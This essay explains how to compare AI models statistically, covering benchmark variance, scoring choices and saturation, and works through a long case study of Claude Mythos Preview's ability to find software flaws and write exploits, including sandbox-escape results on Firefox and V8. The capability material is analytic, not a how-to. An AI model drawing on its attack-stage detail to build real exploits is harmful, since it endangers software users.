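In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines a model's random choices. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023, which has 40 problems. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, also moved scores by up to 15 points. Running one model on different computer clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points, though some of that was probably chance.

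They then retested published methods with the same software, settings tuned for each model, and ten runs on the smallest tests. Several of these methods used reinforcement learning to improve one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% | 84.1% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
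| II-Thought | 32.0% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |

The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in its models or in STILL-3. II-Thought and FastCuRL improved modestly, mostly on the 2024 problems, which the team took as a sign of overfitting. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the tests.

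The distinction between the last two models is less clear than that verdict suggests. FastCuRL gained 7.6 points on the 2024 problems and 4.7 on the 2025 problems, while DeepScaleR gained 8.3 and 8.0. With only 30 problems a year, a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference.

Other gains held up well. Reinforcement learning clearly improved models that had not already been trained in reasoning or following instructions. Oat-Zero, a reinforcement learning method, raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500, although the developer's own instruction-trained version scored 82.9%. Training on worked solutions from larger models was even more reliable. It raised OpenThinker's starting model from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2025. Careful statistics therefore eliminated much of the progress that papers had credited to one popular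 technique, but not progress in general.

### How scoring magnifies a gap

Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 90% of the time and another 97%. Assume the task has 20 steps, every step must be right, and mistakes are independent. The first model then finishes the task 12% of the time and the second 54%, so a 7-point difference in accuracy per step becomes a 42-point difference in task completion.

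| Steps in the task | 90% per step | 97% per step | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 97% | 7 points |
| 5 | 59% | 86% | 27 |
| 20 | 12% | 54% | 42 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 22% | 21 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 5% | 5 |

A benchmark designer can make the same two models look close or far apart by choosing the task length. The gap shrinks on very long tasks because both models nearly always fail.

Whether the 7-point or the 42-point gap matters more depends on how the models are used. Someone who checks each step will notice little difference between them, while someone who hands over whole 20-step jobs will get more than four times as many finished. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues on these grounds that small gains in accuracy can matter a lot. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and raising its accuracy to 99.5% doubles that length to 138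 steps. This calculation is only a guide, because the paper also finds that real models' accuracy changes over a long task and that they may correct their own mistakes.

A hacking test from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 shows how much partial credit can matter. Each model made 250 attempts to turn known Firefox crashes into working attacks. An attempt earned a full point for a working attack and half a point for gaining control of part of the processor's state, which is a step toward one.

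| Model | Full success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.4% | 87.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.4% | 90.0% |

Mythos 5 leads Opus 5 by 36 points on full successes but by only 2.8 on the other measure. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 is nearly as good at identifying vulnerabilities but much worse at exploiting them. Full successes matter more for deciding how dangerous a model is, and readers of a report that gave only the other measure would have missed the 36-point gap.

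### The dispute over emergence

All-or-nothing scoring is also central to the dispute about emergence, the apparently sudden appearance of abilities as models grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that extrapolating from smaller models' performance is not enough to predict such abilities.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring method. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and successive models get each digit right 50%, 70%, 90% and 99% of the time. If only a perfect answer counts, and errors are independent, they score 0.1%, 3%, 35% and 90%. The ability seems to appear suddenly between the second and third models, although accuracy per digit rose steadily. A score that gives credit for each correct digit would show no jump.

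This explanation doesn't account for the sharp rise that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found on MMLU. The rise remained when the scoring gave partial credit, and it seems to have come partly from small models' unfamiliarity with the test format.

The all-or-nothing score is also defensible. An answer with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong, so the third model in the example is far more useful than the second. The argument from scoring is strongest against the claim that such jumps are unpredictable, because someone tracking accuracy per digit could have predicted this one. But they would have had to choose the right partial measure in advance, which is much harder for a task like writing software than for addition.

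A model that scores 35% on a test where its predecessor scored 3% may have made an ordinary improvement, so the jump alone is poor evidence of a new kind of ability.

### Gaps near the ceiling

As scores approach 100%, even a large difference in ability can produce only a small difference in points. A common way to correct for this is to use log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 50% is odds of 1 and 90% is odds of 9. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

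> log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same idea. On any one benchmark, a fixed gap in capability produces the same gap in log-odds, but the gap in points depends on the models' scores. The table shows a log-odds gap of 1 and the number of shared tasks needed to detect it with 80% power under Wang's rule.

| Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap | Tasks needed to detect it |
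|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | 23 points | about 40 |
| 90% | 96.1% | 6 | about 190 |
| 98% | 99.3% | 1.3 | about 980 |

A benchmark is saturated when scores are too near the maximum to separate models. On a saturated benchmark, a new model looks like a minor improvement, and even that improvement is hard to detect. Anthropic dropped the hacking benchmark CyberGym from its Opus 5 report for this reason.

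Near the ceiling, log-odds give great weight to the last few tasks. On 500 tasks, going from 495 correct to 499 raises the log-odds by about 1.6, more than the 1.4 gained by going from 250 to 400. If a few of those last tasks have wrong answer keys, the gap could be an artefact. Also reporting the number of failures shows readers how few tasks a comparison depends on.

### Why "twice as capable" seldom has a meaning

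If one model scores 80% and another 90%, the second solves 1.125 times as many tasks, fails half as often, and has 2.25 times the odds of success. A company could honestly report any of these ratios, but none of them shows that the second model is twice as capable.

The same is true of capability indexes such as Epoch AI's, whose scale has no natural zero. Adding 100 to every score would change the ratios between scores but not the differences. A model that scores 150 is not twice as capable as one that scores 75, just as a 20°C day is not twice as hot as a 10°C day.

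"Twice" makes sense for quantities with a natural zero, such as time, cost or the number of tasks solved, but the ratio still depends on which quantity is used. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model speeds up a piece of software, and the company equates the speed-up with hours of expert work. A 200-fold speed-up counts as 8 hours and a 300-fold one as 40, so the second result is 1.5 times the first in speed-up but five times in hours.

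### One trend, two speed-ups

The choice of scale affects trends as well as comparisons between two models, and trends also depend on where they are taken to begin. In April 2026 Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch index, built mostly on internal benchmarks, to check whether its models were improving faster than before. It fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then divided the second slope by the first. It tried three breakpoints, the models where the first line ends and the second begins.

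| Breakpoint | Earlier slope | Later slope | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

The earlier slope barely depends on the breakpoint. The later slope more than doubles, from 28.8 to 67.4 points a year, when the break is at Opus 4.6, because it then depends almost entirely on the scores of that model and Mythos Preview, which came out about two months apart. An error of 2 points in either score would change a slope over two months by 12 points a year, nearly as much as the whole earlier slope. A 10-point gain would take about four months at the lower estimate and less than two at the higher one.

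Anthropic reported the range, not just the higher figure. It also acknowledged that the trend line had few data points, that few of its benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and that another reasonable set of benchmarks could change the result. It left out models that didn't advance the frontier, so the later Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which fell on the old trend line, had no effect on the ratio. Reading the change in slope as faster progress also assumes that a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as one lower down.

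The next models gave little evidence that the speed-up was continuing. In June, Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5 at 161.3, about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been. It concluded that the old line had shifted up once rather than becoming steadily steeper. In July, Anthropic put Opus 5 at 162.1 and called it "statistically indistinguishable" from Mythos 5, since their 95% intervals overlapped (158.0 to 167.3 for Opus 5 and 157.3 to 165.4 for Mythos 5).

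Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a crude way to compare them, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of benchmarks, which may shift both scores together. A paired interval for the difference could be narrower than the separate intervals suggest. But the published interval for each model may itself be too narrow, because Anthropic produced it by recalculating the index on random selections of 80% of the benchmarks. For a plain average, this method gives an interval only about half as wide as the usual one, unless the evaluator corrects for it.

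Anthropic's September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gave an estimate of 162.0, with an interval from 158.2 to 169.0. That is 0.7 points above Mythos 5 after about three months, in which the old trend would have added about 4 points. With intervals this wide, the small rise is no better evidence of a slowdown than the two data points from the spring were evidence of a fourfold speed-up.

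## A worked case: Claude Mythos Preview against earlier models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but held it back from general release because of its hacking ability. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations, mostly large American technology companies, to look for flaws in their own and open-source software. Critics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the model's hacking ability, and the company did have a commercial interest in the claim, since calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how capable it is.

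The two sides were often arguing about different things, because Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding vulnerabilities (weaknesses in software) and writing exploits (working attacks that use those weaknesses). A model can be much better than its predecessor at one of these skills and only slightly better at the other.

### The Firefox 147 experiment

Anthropic's most striking result was about writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 had found crashes in version 147 of the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, its developer, fixed the flaws behind them in version 148. Anthropic built the Firefox test described earlier from these crashes, sorting them into 50 categories and giving each model five attempts per category, or 250 in all. The models attacked a stand-in for part of the browser that lacked the sandbox, a barrier that confines a web page's code, and the other defences that protect real users.

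The system card shows the results as charts, and a web page called *Firefox 147* transcribes them. The table also includes a second run, for which Anthropic removed the crashes caused by two of the bugs.

| Model | Full success | Full success without the two bugs | At least partial success | At least partial success without the two bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 4.4% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
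| Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | about 0% | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 0.8% | 4.4% | 12.0% |

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's launch-day technical post, reported a contrast of 181 working exploits to two, a ratio of about 90.

The comparison was fair in some important ways. All three models had the same task, tools and number of attempts. Mythos Preview's training data is also unlikely to have included descriptions of the flaws, because Anthropic had reported them to Mozilla only about two months before the launch.

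In each of the 250 attempts, the model had the whole set of crashes, whichever category the attempt started from, and almost all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two bugs. This made the test close to 250 repeats of one task. The 72.4% therefore shows how reliably the model could spot and exploit two particular bugs, but it is little evidence of what share of other bugs it could exploit. Treating the attempts as independent samples of Firefox bugs would give a standard error of under 3 points, which understates the uncertainty about that share.

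In the second run, which excluded the two bugs, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 in full successes fell from 71.6 points to 4.4, but its lead in at least partial successes grew from 68.8 points to 77.6. On the remaining bugs, Mythos Preview could nearly always gain some control but could rarely finish the attack.

Removing the two bugs also reversed the order of the older models. Opus 4.6 had led Sonnet 4.6 by about 11 points on at least partial success, but without those bugs it trailed by about 4. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggested that Sonnet had recognised the two best bugs, failed to exploit them and neglected the others. If so, the original test understated Sonnet's ability.

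Anthropic also counted distinct bugs, which is a better measure of breadth. Mythos Preview could exploit four, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The new model was clearly better, since Opus had the same two bugs available and succeeded twice in 250 attempts. But the result doesn't justify expecting a 90-fold advantage on other software. The same caution applies to newer models, because Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 still used Firefox 147.

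### 271 flaws in Firefox 150

Mozilla then used Mythos Preview to search for new flaws and fixed 271 of them in Firefox 150. Opus 4.6 had found 22 of the flaws fixed in Firefox 148, so Mythos Preview seems to be twelve times better at finding them.

But the browser version, the length of the search and the software around the model had also changed. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the first flaws came from Anthropic in February. Mozilla then built its own pipeline, which runs many copies of a model in parallel, has them test suspected flaws, removes duplicates and passes the results to engineers. Mozilla started with Opus 4.6, which already found an "impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities, and switched to Mythos Preview when it got access. It credits both the better models and its own better methods.

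Mozilla's monthly totals also rose. It fixed roughly 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The April figure includes 41 bugs that outsiders reported and 111 others that Mozilla found internally. About a third of those 111 came from running other models in the same pipeline. Mozilla doesn't say how much compute it gave each model, so readers can't calculate a success rate from these numbers.

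The count also depends on the unit. Mozilla's public advisories group the 316 bugs it found internally for Firefox 150 into three numbered entries. For the older model, Carlini and colleagues mention 112 genuine Firefox bugs that Anthropic reported, about five times the usual figure of 22. Severity is easier to judge, since Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high. But Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to check, so a high rating doesn't mean that an attacker could use the bug.

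To isolate the model's contribution, Mozilla would have to run Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview through the finished pipeline, on the same code and with the same budget. The existing comparison probably overstates Mythos Preview's advantage, because Mythos Preview had the better pipeline. But the comparison is also biased in the other direction, because Opus searched first and Mozilla had fixed some of the easier flaws before Mythos Preview ran.

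### What the critics tested

The best-known challenge came from AISLE, a company whose system finds and repairs vulnerabilities using models from several developers. Its founder, Fort, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the system around the model matters more than the model. AISLE has an interest in that conclusion because it has such a system.

Fort gave small, cheap models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight detected the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system. Their results differed sharply on a much subtler flaw in OpenBSD. One small open model reconstructed the whole problem, while another labelled the code safe.

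These models had far more help than Mythos Preview. Fort had picked out the faulty function for them, explained its role and in some cases hinted at what to look for. He acknowledged this and said the results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an unaided search. He had also chosen only flaws that Mythos Preview was known to have found, so his test could not show small models beating it, only matching it, or measure how many other flaws they would miss.

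The first version of the test also didn't count false alarms, so a program that calls all code vulnerable would have scored eight out of eight. When a reader pointed out that one model still reported the flaw after FreeBSD had fixed it, Fort ran the models on both the vulnerable and the fixed code and published the results. Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, gave models the whole 1,653-line file instead of the isolated function, inside a simple scanner that reviews each suspected flaw several times. The two tests had three models in common.

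| Model | Function alone: found the flaw | Function alone: cleared the fixed code | Whole file in the scanner: found the flaw | Whole file in the scanner: cleared the fixed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

GPT-OSS-20b wrongly flagged the fixed code every time it ran on its own, but never when it ran inside the scanner. There were too few runs for the exact figures to mean much, but the difference shows how much a system can help.

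The scanner also found new bugs. Fort ran it over about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core, which produced hundreds of suspected flaws, and then reviewed the 30 or 40 most promising with the help of stronger AI tools. Several were real. The whole follow-up cost under $100. The scanner did less well on flaws that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used security library. It reliably detected only a handful, and Fort notes that the one in his table is the one it detected most reliably, so that row isn't typical.

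Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools, so it has a commercial interest in its finding that models do better when conventional software first narrows the search. It simply asked five models to find the vulnerability in a file, without hints, and ran each model eight times on the OpenBSD flaw and eight times on the FreeBSD one. Semgrep reported that none of them found either flaw.

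That verdict depends heavily on the scoring. To get full marks, a model had to make the right flaw its main finding and explain every part of how it worked. When given the entire FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 identified the correct function in seven of eight runs, but it named something else first, so Semgrep scored these as secondary findings. GPT-5.4 made the right function its main finding twice but explained the flaw only partly.

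The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the faulty function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each explained part of the FreeBSD flaw in all eight runs. On OpenBSD, Opus gave two of the three parts of the explanation in seven runs and all three in the eighth. A security engineer who received those answers would probably have found the bug. Naming the function proves little here, though, because the models saw only one. Semgrep's summary is also harsher than its data in places. For example, Semgrep describes five of DeepSeek R1's FreeBSD answers as misses, but in its tables it gives two or three of them credit for part of the explanation.

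AISLE and Semgrep both tested GPT-5.4 on the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw. It succeeded in all three runs with AISLE's scanner, but with Semgrep's plain request it succeeded only partly, in two of eight runs. The scoring rules differed, but this is still decent evidence that the surrounding system affects whether a model finds a known flaw.

Neither company ran Mythos Preview, so neither measured the gap between it and other models. Both also searched much less than Anthropic did. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic found the OpenBSD flaw during about a thousand runs across the project's files, at a total cost of under $20,000. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Anthropic's agents could also run the program and test their ideas, while Semgrep describes only a prompt. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*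 (2026) uses a fixed scaffold for six such flaws, which addresses the difference in scaffolding. But any test built from flaws that Mythos Preview found still selects for its successes.

### Writing exploits under closer control

Two academic benchmarks published in May 2026 give much better evidence about exploits, because their results include Mythos Preview and they were too hard for other models to get the maximum score.

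In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Each model got a description of the flaw and the code that fixed it, so the benchmark doesn't test whether models can find flaws. All the models ran in the same software with the same tools, and V8's normal defences were switched on. Each model had three runs per flaw, with up to 300 turns per run. Programs, not an AI judge, checked how far each attack got. The table shows the number of flaws on which each model reached each stage in at least one of its three runs.

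| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside the engine's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Got past the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choice | 18 | 0 | 0 |

If the two models were equally good, the probability that one would succeed on all 18 flaws where their results differed would be below one in 100,000, so chance is a very poor explanation for the 18-to-0 result. The size of the gap is less certain. With only 41 flaws, the 95% interval for Mythos Preview's 44% success rate runs from about 29% to 59%. That rate also takes the best of three runs, and a single run would succeed less often.

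The size of the gap also depends on which stages are scored. A benchmark that stopped at triggering the flaw would put Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5 by 37 to 27. Averaging over all the stages gives a gap in between. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites ExploitBench scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8.

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 had the same turn limit, but an average run cost $204 with Mythos Preview and $30 with Opus, so Opus could have had almost seven times as many attempts for the same money. Lee and Brumley limited turns rather than cost because a cost limit would penalise expensive models. They also found that failed runs stopped with widely varying numbers of turns left, which suggests that the turn limit wasn't the main obstacle. Extra attempts might have helped Opus a little, but it didn't get past the sandbox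 in any of its 123 main runs.

The scaffold mattered less than the model here. With OpenAI's Codex software, GPT-5.5 fully exploited one flaw instead of none. Prompts that urged the models on during a run raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained some control from 13 to 22. The same prompts lowered that number from 16 to 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and lowered the number of flaws Mythos Preview fully exploited from 18 to 16.

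All 41 flaws were public, so Mythos Preview could have relied partly on memory. Carlini and colleagues saw it refer to published walkthroughs when it attacked some known flaws in Linux, and Anthropic applied its filter for memorised solutions to coding benchmarks but not to this one. But Opus 4.7 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and probably had a similar chance to learn about the flaws. Mythos Preview also exploited one flaw more reliably than any published attack had, using a plan that Lee had privately discussed and dismissed as too complex.

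The other benchmark, *ExploitGym* (2026), is larger, with 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15. Counting attacks through other flaws as well raises the totals to 226 and 36. This widens the gap from 142 tasks to 190 but lowers the ratio from about 10 to about 6.

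GPT-5.5 came much closer, with 120 successes according to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026). Mythos Preview's lead is only 4.1 percentage points, but that is about three standard errors by Wang's rule because there were so many tasks. The conditions were also looser than in ExploitBench. Each model used its developer's recommended software and had two hours per task, a limit that favours models with fast servers. Lee and Brumley note that the number of turns models completed in that time varied about eightfold.

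The main runs also had security defences switched off, which may explain much of the difference between the two benchmarks. If GPT-5.5 can exploit many flaws in unprotected software but rarely gets past a sandbox, it will look close to Mythos Preview on ExploitGym and far behind it on ExploitBench.

Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks. Lee and Brumley checked its ExploitBench results and transcripts, so those figures are more trustworthy than an unchecked company report. Cheng and colleagues also used a test that Anthropic had helped build, with 12 digital contracts that attackers had robbed after every model's training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money, $15 million more than the next-best model. Leaked answers can't explain this lead, but a few valuable contracts could account for most of it, and each model had eight tries.

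### Two checkpoints and some saturated tests

People who thought GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview had some evidence for it, partly because evaluators had tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview under one name. Anthropic had given outside testers an early checkpoint before the launch, and the Glasswing companies received a stronger one.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early and a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview. One of its tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the early checkpoint completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The early checkpoint failed a second simulation, called Cooling Tower. AISI's later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber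 capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed the first attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the first attack in 3 of 10.

GPT-5.5 tied with the early checkpoint and trailed the newer one. Both comparisons are accurate, but the Glasswing companies used the newer checkpoint. With ten attempts each, however, two equally good models would produce a gap at least as wide as 6 to 3 about a quarter of the time. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, and every model was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit.

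Saturated benchmarks added to the confusion. Mythos Preview solved the six longest of AISI's shorter hacking tasks every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and also the sixth once AISI removed a token limit. Mythos Preview also solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran.

On CyberGym, where models reproduce known flaws, Anthropic reported 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6. The real gap may be smaller, because Opus's score later rose to 74%, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch AI also suspects that faulty task descriptions leave little room for higher scores.

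Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them about exploits, into an index like its general index. The released Mythos Preview scored at the level that the trend since early 2025 would have reached about seven months later (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend (interval: 1 to 5 months).

The index has some of the weaknesses it is meant to average out. Many scores come from developers, and the benchmarks allow different numbers of attempts. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from four tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The seven-month estimate also depends on where the earlier trend line is placed, as does the speed-up in Anthropic's own index. But even the low end of the interval puts the model ahead of that trend, and the tests behind the estimate don't all share the same flaws.

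Anthropic's claim about writing exploits holds up. Mythos Preview was far better at it than Opus 4.6 and better than GPT-5.5, although its lead over GPT-5.5 ranges from modest to enormous depending on the defences in place and how much of an attack counts as success.

### How much better was it at finding flaws?

The evidence on finding flaws is much weaker. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding them in source code. The closest is an internal Anthropic test in which a model gets one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and tries to cause the most serious crash it can. Carlini and colleagues report 595 crashes in the two mildest categories for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275, if the published categories don't overlap. At the most serious level, complete control of the program, Mythos Preview succeeded ten times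 and the older models never did. Mythos Preview was therefore a little over twice as good at causing a crash, and its advantage was much larger at using a crash to take control of the program.

Results from real software are more dramatic. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations published 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 level, and 262% more in May. Spending also rose sharply, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Carlini and colleagues themselves wrote that Opus 4.6 had found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked. The enthusiastic reports from Glasswing companies are also somewhat weaker evidence because these companies received the free credits.

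Mosk tried to separate the effect of Glasswing from the general rise in AI-assisted searching. He compared 13 companies that had access with Chinese and Russian technology companies, which Anthropic's rules had excluded before the model existed. Relative to the excluded companies, those with access more than doubled their published vulnerabilities, adding about 36 per company per month, and took no longer to fix them. Outside researchers, who didn't have the model, reported about half as many flaws as before in the software of the companies with access, so some of the extra discoveries may be flaws that outsiders would otherwise have reported.

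The comparison group makes this better evidence than a before-and-after count. But Anthropic didn't choose the companies at random. Mosk also measures the effect of joining the programme, which brought free credits and probably more staff time as well as a better model. And he compares Mythos Preview with whatever AI tools the excluded companies had, which may have been weaker than Opus 4.6.

Sceptics often cite curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there and raised four false alarms, and that curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. But several AI scanners had already searched curl, which is also among the most heavily audited programs in the world. If only one or two flaws remained, even a perfect searcher could have found no more. The result shows that earlier tools had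 left little for Mythos Preview to find in curl, but not how the models would compare on code that nobody had searched. Firefox was closer to that condition, because Mozilla's large-scale search had only just begun.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. This is plausible, since a model that can write an exploit can prove that a flaw is real. But the published figures don't directly compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6. Expert reviewers agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but Carlini and colleagues give no such figure for Opus 4.6. As for false alarms, all 112 of Opus 4.6's Firefox reports were genuine.

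For the same number of attempts, Mythos Preview was probably better at finding flaws, by a factor closer to two than to twelve. It is unclear whether it found more for the same money. If each Mythos Preview attempt cost about seven times as much as an Opus attempt, as on ExploitBench, the older model might have found more flaws per dollar, at least until it ran out of easy ones.

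## How to design and report a comparison that can be trusted

A fair comparison, such as a matched test of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 in Mozilla's pipeline, requires few unusual skills. Mostly, the evaluator has to make certain decisions before seeing the scores, although people often make them afterwards.

### A protocol for one comparison

Suppose a developer has built a new coding model, B, and wants to say how much better it is than its predecessor, A. It could proceed like this:

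1. State the claim and the smallest gap that matters. The developer might claim that B completes more software repairs than A at the same cost per task, and decide that a lead under 5 points isn't worth announcing. This blocks the habit of running many tests and building the claim around the best result. The price is a narrower claim than the marketing department would like.
2. Fix the checkpoints, tasks, budgets and main measure in advance, with rules for crashes, refusals and cheating. The developer then can't drop awkward tasks or switch to a more flattering score, but it may be stuck with a choice it regrets. Software can enforce part of the plan. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the test program checked the model's identifier after every call and stopped if it didn't match the registered version.
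3. Tune both models equally, on tasks that aren't in the final test. This prevents both a neglected baseline and settings fitted to the test. It uses up tasks, and engineers have to spend time on a model they are about to replace.
4. Run A and B side by side, in random order, in a common scaffold and again in the best scaffold found for each. An outage or a server update will then affect both models about equally, and neither gets an unannounced advantage in software. Using two setups doubles the number of runs.
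5. Score the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Programs grade most coding tasks, but people still decide whether a crash was the model's fault or a solution was a cheat, and they may be more lenient with the model they hope will win. Hiding the names is cheap, though a model's style can give it away.
6. Report every run, including pilots, crashes and abandoned settings. This stops the developer from publishing the best of many tries, but it has to show results that make B look worse.
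7. Release the logs, so that others can find cheating and scoring errors. Logs can expose test answers and trade secrets. The developer could publish the result for each task and show the full logs only to an outside reviewer.

If both models score about 60% and the overlap in the tasks they solve is typical, the developer needs about 750 tasks to detect a 5-point lead reliably. The 95% interval for the lead will then extend about 3.5 points either way, so a measured lead of 1 point would rule out a 5-point lead.

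NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network representing nine countries and the European Union, suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70% to 80% of a benchmark's tasks for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. It adds that the absolute number of tuning tasks matters more than the percentage. On a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, the rule would leave 200 to 300 for the final test, too few to detect a gap smaller than about 8 to 10 points. A developer could instead tune on 250 tasks and keep 750 for the final test.

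The two setups might give results like these:

| Setup | A | B | B's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common scaffold | 60% | 67% | 7 points (3.5 to 10.5) |
| Best scaffold for each | 66% | 68% | 2 points (−1.4 to 5.4) |

B is clearly better in the common scaffold. A customer who already runs A in its best scaffold may gain little by switching to B, although the interval doesn't quite rule out a 5-point improvement. A launch chart showing only the first row would be accurate but mislead that customer.

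### What preregistration adds

Outsiders can't tell whether the developer made its plan before or after seeing the scores unless the plan has a reliable date. Preregistration provides one because the researcher files the plan in a registry before collecting the data.

Psychologists adopted preregistration after many published findings failed to replicate. In a large 2015 replication project, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites this project and early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. Preregistration could produce this pattern by reducing selective reporting, though researchers who preregister may also differ in other ways.

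Vaccaro tested whether language models' estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong shift away from the number. With that much freedom, a researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

Vaccaro writes about experiments on AI behaviour and considers ordinary benchmarks harder to manipulate because their tasks and scoring are fixed. Agent benchmarks probably fall between the two, since evaluators still choose the scaffold and the budget.

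Vaccaro's preregistration template covers the exact model versions, full prompts, budgets, retry limits and rules for excluding answers. Researchers can also register a design in stages if they write the decision rules first. For example, the coding developer could state that it will switch to a harder set of tasks if A solves more than 90% of a pilot sample.

Vaccaro argues that preregistration still matters when AI experiments are cheap enough for anyone to rerun, because the low cost also makes it easier to search for a setting that gives a flattering result. Publishing the code doesn't solve this, because it lets others repeat the final experiment but doesn't show what the researchers tried first.

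### Departures from the plan

Following a flawed plan exactly may produce a worse study than departing from it. If researchers record each departure, readers can judge whether the results could have influenced it. A useful record includes what changed, when it changed, whether anyone had seen the scores by then, and what the original plan would have shown.

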